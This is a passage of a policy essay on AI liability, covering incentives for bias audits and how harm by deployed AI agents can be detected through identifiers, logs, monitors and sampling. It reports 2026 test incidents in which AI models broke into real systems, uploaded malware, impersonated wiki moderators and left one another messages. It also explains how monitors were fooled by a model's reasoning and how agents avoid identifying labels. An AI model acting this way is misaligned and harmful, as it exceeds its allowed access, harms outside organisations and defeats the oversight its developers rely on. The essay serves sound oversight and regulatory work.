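The employer does best by not checking, unless the audit would save it enough in future fines. A bigger fine strengthens the incentive not to check. With a $20 million fine, auditing and staying silent would cost $1.13 million more than never checking, up from $590,000 at the original fine. New York City's auditors described similar behaviour, saying some clients had paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them.

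The $200,000 penalty that satisfied Kaplow and Shavell's condition would persuade an employer that already knew about a violation to report it, but it is too high to persuade one that would first have to pay to find out whether it had broken the law. If leniency were the only incentive, the penalty would have to fall to about $33,000, and a company could then break the law on purpose, report itself and pay almost nothing.

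**A duty to monitor** avoids this problem. If the law required the audit and the regulator had a 50% chance of catching an employer that skipped it, a $100,000 fine would make auditing and reporting as cheap as never checking. Skipping an audit is much easier to prove than discrimination, so a 50% chance is realistic if the regulator asks employers for their audit reports. Article 72 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how they perform after sale, although this requirement is subject to the same practical delay as the reporting duty. Under any such duty, a company can choose a test that is unlikely to find anything, so the law also has to specify what the test must cover.

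**Credit for finding violations** can be more precise than a flat discount. Arlen and Kraakman favour a high standard penalty with separate reductions for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. Even a company that does all three should pay something, so that it has a reason to prevent violations. The EPA programme does part of this. The agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, reports it within 21 days and meets other conditions. A company that finds the violation by chance can get a 75% reduction. In both cases the agency can still take back what the company gained. This removes the profit from deliberate violations, but costs little for a company whose tool was biased by accident and saved it little money.

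Some US states have gone further by keeping companies' internal environmental audits out of court. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the risk companies take when they look for their own violations, but rejected applicants would lose some of the best evidence they could hope to get.

**Separate penalties for concealment** target companies that look for violations and then hide what they find. If the employer in the example finds bias and deletes the audit report, p might fall back to 2%. Its expected fine would be $200,000, the same as the penalty for reporting. Adding a $10 million fine for the deletion would raise the expected fine to $400,000 and make reporting the better choice. This works only if the regulator can tell that a report existed. A law could require auditors to notify the regulator when they begin an audit, without disclosing the results, so that it would know to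 ask for a missing report.

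## Detecting harm done by deployed AI agents

A company can report only the harm it knows about. An AI agent can take thousands of actions overnight with no employee watching, so the company that runs it may know as little as the victim about the harm the agent does. Finding the harm then depends on records, and no single party holds all of them.

### What each party can see

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop asks an AI agent to get quotes on oak tables from cheaper suppliers. A software company, the deployer, built the agent on a large developer's model. Overnight, the agent finds a wholesaler's staff password in a public file, logs in to the wholesaler's sales database and copies the discounts that a rival shop gets.

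| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The text going into the model and the actions the model asks for | Whether anyone had authorised the login |
| Deployer of the agent | Each action and its result | Whether the wholesaler objects, or who else is affected |
| User (the shop's owner) | A list of quotes, perhaps with a summary of the steps | Most of the steps |
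| Service acted upon (the wholesaler) | A login with a valid password | That an AI agent made it, and for whom |
| Stranger harmed (the rival shop) | Nothing | Everything |

The rival has no record that could reveal the harm. The wholesaler has such a record but no obvious reason to check it, because the password worked. The deployer and the developer have the fullest records, but searching them may only create liability.

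### Who noticed the break-ins of 2026

Developers publish little about what their customers' agents do wrong, so the best evidence comes from tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each case, the model's task was to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test's setup had left it connected.

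Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already covered three of the four incidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It found the three incidents on July 24 and notified the affected organisations on July 27. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

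The fourth break-in happened in January. Anthropic's July search missed it because the search left out some test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found it in August, at least six months later, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Google and Meta have disclosed less. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported it (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular, the company that ran the tests for Google, Meta and Anthropic, said it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Google said it made sure the three companies knew, but the statement quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) doesn't specify when it did so or whether they had already noticed. On August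 5, Meta confirmed a single break-in, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta blamed Irregular's setup but did not say publicly who had noticed the break-in or whether the other company knew.

Unlike most victims, Hugging Face discovered the harm itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's security software, which uses AI to sort through warning signs, detected the intrusion within days. But the company couldn't tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified itself five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

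| Break-ins | Who noticed first | Time until somebody noticed | Did the affected organisations know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three from April onwards | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Two did not; Anthropic had not yet reached the third |
| Anthropic, one in January | Anthropic | At least six months | Not until Anthropic told them, as far as is known |
| Google, three in May | Unclear, possibly Irregular | Two to three months, if it was Irregular | Google told them, on an unknown date |
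| Meta, one | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face | Days | Yes, but not whose model it was |

Many of these discoveries seem to trace back to Hugging Face detecting and disclosing an intrusion. Its disclosure helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, and OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular, which had also run the Google and Meta tests. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the other break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer.

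There may also be more incidents. Irregular's own account of them gave no total and no dates, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

Detection is probably harder once customers are using the agents. Anthropic could search its test runs freely because it had stored them and they contained no customer information. A deployer may have promised its customers that it would delete such records, or may never have kept them.

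### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three ways to make agents easier to trace: identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier is a label on an agent's actions that lets whoever deals with the agent see that an AI agent is involved, and which one. It can also link to details such as the underlying model and the company responsible for the agent.

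Anyone can fake a simple label, so a reliable one needs a digital signature. The deployer proves its identity to a registrar and receives a secret key, which its agent uses to sign every request. The wholesaler's website checks the signature against a public register and stores the label with its record of the login. If the wholesaler later discovers the copying, it can take the label to the deployer, which can look up the customer. The wholesaler doesn't need to know the customer's name unless there is a dispute. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to tie an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible.

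The name an AI agent signs doesn't prove where the agent came from. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that were using a German-language wiki to share answers to their assigned tasks. Some signed themselves "OpenAIResearcher", according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). But anyone could have typed that name, and the agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators. The researchers needed other evidence, including server logs that pointed to cloud infrastructure OpenAI sometimes uses.

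Even signed labels can't distinguish between agents that share one. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had given many agents the same password for an internal software store, according to its technical report on the incident. A record of the password's use can't show which agent used it.

An agent can also avoid labels by behaving like a person. The furniture shop's agent logged in with a staff member's password, so the wholesaler had no reason to ask for a label. Avoiding labels is easiest with an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers, because the operator can remove any labelling software. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could refuse unlabelled agents and cloud companies could require labels on the agents they host. These measures would cover many businesses, but not someone who runs an agent at home and makes it look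 like an ordinary visitor.

### Action logs

An action log records what an agent did, when, with which tool and with what result. If one agent hands work to another, the log should record that too. The deployer normally keeps the log and decides who may read it, though a court or regulator may be able to demand a copy.

In the Hugging Face case, logs showed how the attack happened, but neither Hugging Face's records nor OpenAI's were enough on their own to connect it to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face used a record of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack and work out which passwords the intruder had obtained. OpenAI meanwhile found a set of Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had left on another service. When the two companies compared notes on July 20, they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords and that OpenAI's server name had appeared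 in Hugging Face's investigation.

A log can show that a login succeeded without showing that it was unauthorised. The deployer can delete entries or never create them, and an agent that gains control of the computer storing the log may be able to change it. To make later changes detectable, the deployer can send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that will no longer match if anybody alters the log. The outside body learns nothing about the log's contents but can later check whether they have changed. This doesn't help if the deployer left something out from the start.

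An operator who runs an agent on an open-weight model may keep no log. In that case, the only record of the agent's actions is held by the service it used, so websites' own security logs become more important as open-weight models improve.

### Monitoring by the provider

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check the model's actions as they happen. It usually does this with another AI model, since people can't read everything. Normally, only the developer's staff see the resulting alarms.

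Harmful actions are hard to detect mainly because they are rare. Suppose agents take 10 million actions in a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is for a harmful action. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking a day's alarms takes about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people. Ten reviewers could check 960 alarms a day and would find about nine harmful actions. So although the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, the reviewers would identify only about 9% of them.

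With the same ten reviewers, a monitor that flagged every harmful action would increase the number they find only slightly, from nine to about ten. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would increase it to about 79.

A second monitor can help filter these alarms. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would have about 180 to check, 81 of them real. This assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. The second adds little if the same misleading text causes errors in both.

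Anthropic later searched for break-ins on a much larger scale. It first scanned roughly 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged records, and no others as serious. It can't show how many incidents both stages missed.

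Monitors that stop an agent immediately have to be even more accurate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a harmless job of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked the three main break-ins. It doesn't use those filters in security tests because they raise too many alarms on work that is supposed to involve hacking.

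A monitor also needs information about what the agent is allowed to do. Another of Anthropic's filters, which blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent, would have stopped 66% of the actions in one break-in but only 7% in another. Anthropic suspects the second break-in looked too much like the ordinary exercises the filter had instructions to allow.

A developer can't monitor an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer. If the computer is rented from a cloud company, that company might notice unusual network traffic, but it usually can't tell what the agent is trying to do.

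### What random samples can show

A regulator might check a random sample of logs instead of relying on the company's monitor. This works well for common problems. If 2% of log entries lack a required detail, a sample of 10,000 would usually give an estimate between 1.7% and 2.3%.

Sampling works badly for rare harm. In the example, one action in 100,000 is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no harmful actions. Finding none would show only that the full 10 million actions probably include fewer than 3,000 harmful ones, when the actual number is 100. A sample would need about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action, and about 1.5 million to estimate the number of harmful actions to within 50%.

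Sampling the riskiest actions is more useful. Suppose 1% of actions, or 100,000, involve logging in to an outside company's system, and 80 of the 100 harmful actions are among them. A random sample of 10,000 of these logins would contain about eight harmful ones. It would include none of the other 20 harmful actions, so some of the sample should still come from ordinary actions.

A regulator can also estimate what share of harmful actions a monitor misses by planting imitations of them. If the monitor flags 180 of 200 imitations, it catches about 90% of actions like those, with a margin of four or five percentage points. That rate may not hold for harmful actions that differ from the imitations. Anthropic admits that before these break-ins it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits.

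### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may reveal why an agent did something, but the break-ins show that it can also mislead.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems ran it. PyPI's security system removed the software in less than an hour. This stopped the immediate danger, but PyPI did not know that an AI agent had uploaded the software.

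Anthropic later replayed the record to one of its monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't always work. In a break-in by an unreleased research model, the monitor reacted only to text in which the model described the harm it had caused, and would probably have missed the incident without it. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, but that would also produce more false alarms.

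Human investigators can also rely too heavily on a model's reasoning. In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' reasoning that they had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It had since rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the signs were unmistakable.

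Anthropic also notes that models don't always write out everything they are thinking, so a record with no suspicious reasoning proves little. The problem may grow. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and other research to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

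Enforcement should depend as little as possible on what a model appeared to intend. Investigators can establish from the logs on both sides whether an agent entered a system without permission and what it copied. The model's written reasoning can help them decide where to look, but an innocent explanation there shouldn't clear the company that ran the agent. California's duty to report models that deceive their developers will be harder to enforce than a duty to report unauthorised access, because deception is harder to establish from actions alone.

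### Investigating an incident

Taylor and colleagues treat incident investigation as a separate part of oversight, alongside auditing models before release and monitoring them in use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into features of the system, such as its training data; circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page; and errors by the agent, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, according to the paper, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documents about the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

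In the furniture example, the log would show that the agent used the wholesaler's password. The deployer's documents would show whether it had told the agent not to use passwords it found online. Investigators could run the same version of the agent again to see how often it uses such passwords. The deployer would need to preserve that version and its settings, because an update could make the behaviour disappear.

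A weakness here is that companies control access to their own records and staff. Anthropic has given METR this access for an initial eight weeks, but only under an agreement that Anthropic chose to sign. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute investigated a different incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The institute published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection, and The Record contrasts this disclosure with Irregular's account.

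Safety filters on commercial AI models can hinder victims' investigations. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with these models, the filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Developers could avoid this problem by exempting verified investigators in advance.

Investigators can download and test the model behind an open-weight agent, an advantage they don't have with a secret commercial model. But they may not know which model the agent used, how the operator changed it or who the operator is.

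Somebody also has to act on the warnings. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to a test but decided the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the messages even after another alert in early July. Days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Deployers should therefore make one employee responsible for responding to alarms. Where several agents work as a team, one of them should be assigned to raise the alarm.

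### Who should keep the logs, and what if they are missing?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, although the proposed postponement would delay this duty too. Most shopping and coding agents don't count as high-risk. Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the ones from January.

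The deployer is best placed to keep the action log because it sees both the agent's actions and their results. The developer should record which model version answered each request. Neither duty should fall on ordinary users, who rarely have the means to record what an agent does.

A company may save money by deleting its AI agent's logs if there is no penalty for doing so. Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage, and the victim has an 80% chance of winning a lawsuit with the log but only 10% without it. The company's expected liability is $800,000 if it keeps the log and $100,000 if it deletes it. If courts presumed that the agent caused the damage whenever a required log was missing, and the victim then won 90% of the time, deleting the log would raise the expected liability to $900,000.

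Existing law does something similar. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that if an employer fails to keep proper records of working hours, employees can prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer must then disprove them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. It compensates only individuals, so a company such as the wholesaler couldn't use it.

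The general US rule on lost electronic records is much weaker. A federal court can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side. The duty to preserve records also usually begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days will therefore seldom be penalised if nobody had discovered the harm by then.

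If missing logs create a presumption against a deployer, the deployer should be able to rebut it with other evidence, and it should cover only what the logs would have recorded. Otherwise, a small deployer whose storage failed could pay for damage that another agent caused. A victim who doesn't know which company to sue can't use the presumption, so it also depends on identifiers or some other way of tracing the agent.

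Regulators can check for missing or altered logs before anybody is harmed. An official could sign up as an ordinary customer, give the agent a few harmless tasks, record what it does and later ask the deployer for the log of that session. If the log was missing or altered, the regulator could use the official's record to prove the violation without a victim.

### Rewards for outsiders who trace an agent

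OpenAI learned about the German wiki long before the public did. Researchers at collusion.wiki report that visits from OpenAI-related internet addresses began on June 21 and that the agents' posts stopped abruptly the next day. Stan (2026) writes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that OpenAI "knew about the May incident and did not disclose it". The public found out on September 4 because outside researchers had gone looking for uncontrolled agents on the open web. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI then acknowledged the incident.

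No deadline appears to have required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident sooner. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

A reward could encourage more such searches. If a search costs $5,000 and one in 20 traces a harmful agent to its operator, the reward has to be at least $100,000 to cover the cost. A regulator could pay it once the operator's logs confirm the match. As with other bounties, the regulator would have to refuse claims from anyone connected with the violator. It should also refuse to pay for evidence obtained by breaking into the operator's computers.

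Such rewards would work best when an agent leaves public traces, as on the wiki. The furniture shop's agent left its traces in the wholesaler's private records, which outsiders couldn't see. Website owners could share suspicious entries from their records with approved researchers, who might notice the same agent in several companies' records.

### The privacy cost

An agent's log can contain its user's emails, passwords, medical appointments and bank details. Storing all this for years would give thieves a new target and tempt the police, employers and the companies that store it to look through it.

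A deployer could keep a basic record of an agent's actions for several years and the full contents for a few months, or longer if somebody reports an incident. The basic record would include the time, the agent's identifier, the service it contacted and the type of action. In the furniture example, it would show that the shop's agent logged in to the wholesaler at 2:14 a.m., and the wholesaler's own log would show what the agent copied. Together these would be enough to trace the agent, even after the deployer had deleted the full contents.

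Even a basic record can reveal that someone's agent contacted a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer. Regulators should therefore see a record only when investigating a specific incident or conducting a random audit, and the deployer should log every time anyone opens one. Real-time monitoring is more intrusive because software reads the full contents of every session, including the vast majority in which nothing goes wrong.

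Customers who dislike having their agents' activity logged can switch to open-weight models on their own computers, and some will have good reasons to, such as protecting patients' records. But if strict logging rules lead many customers to switch, developers and deployers will see less of what agents do, and more harm may go undiscovered.
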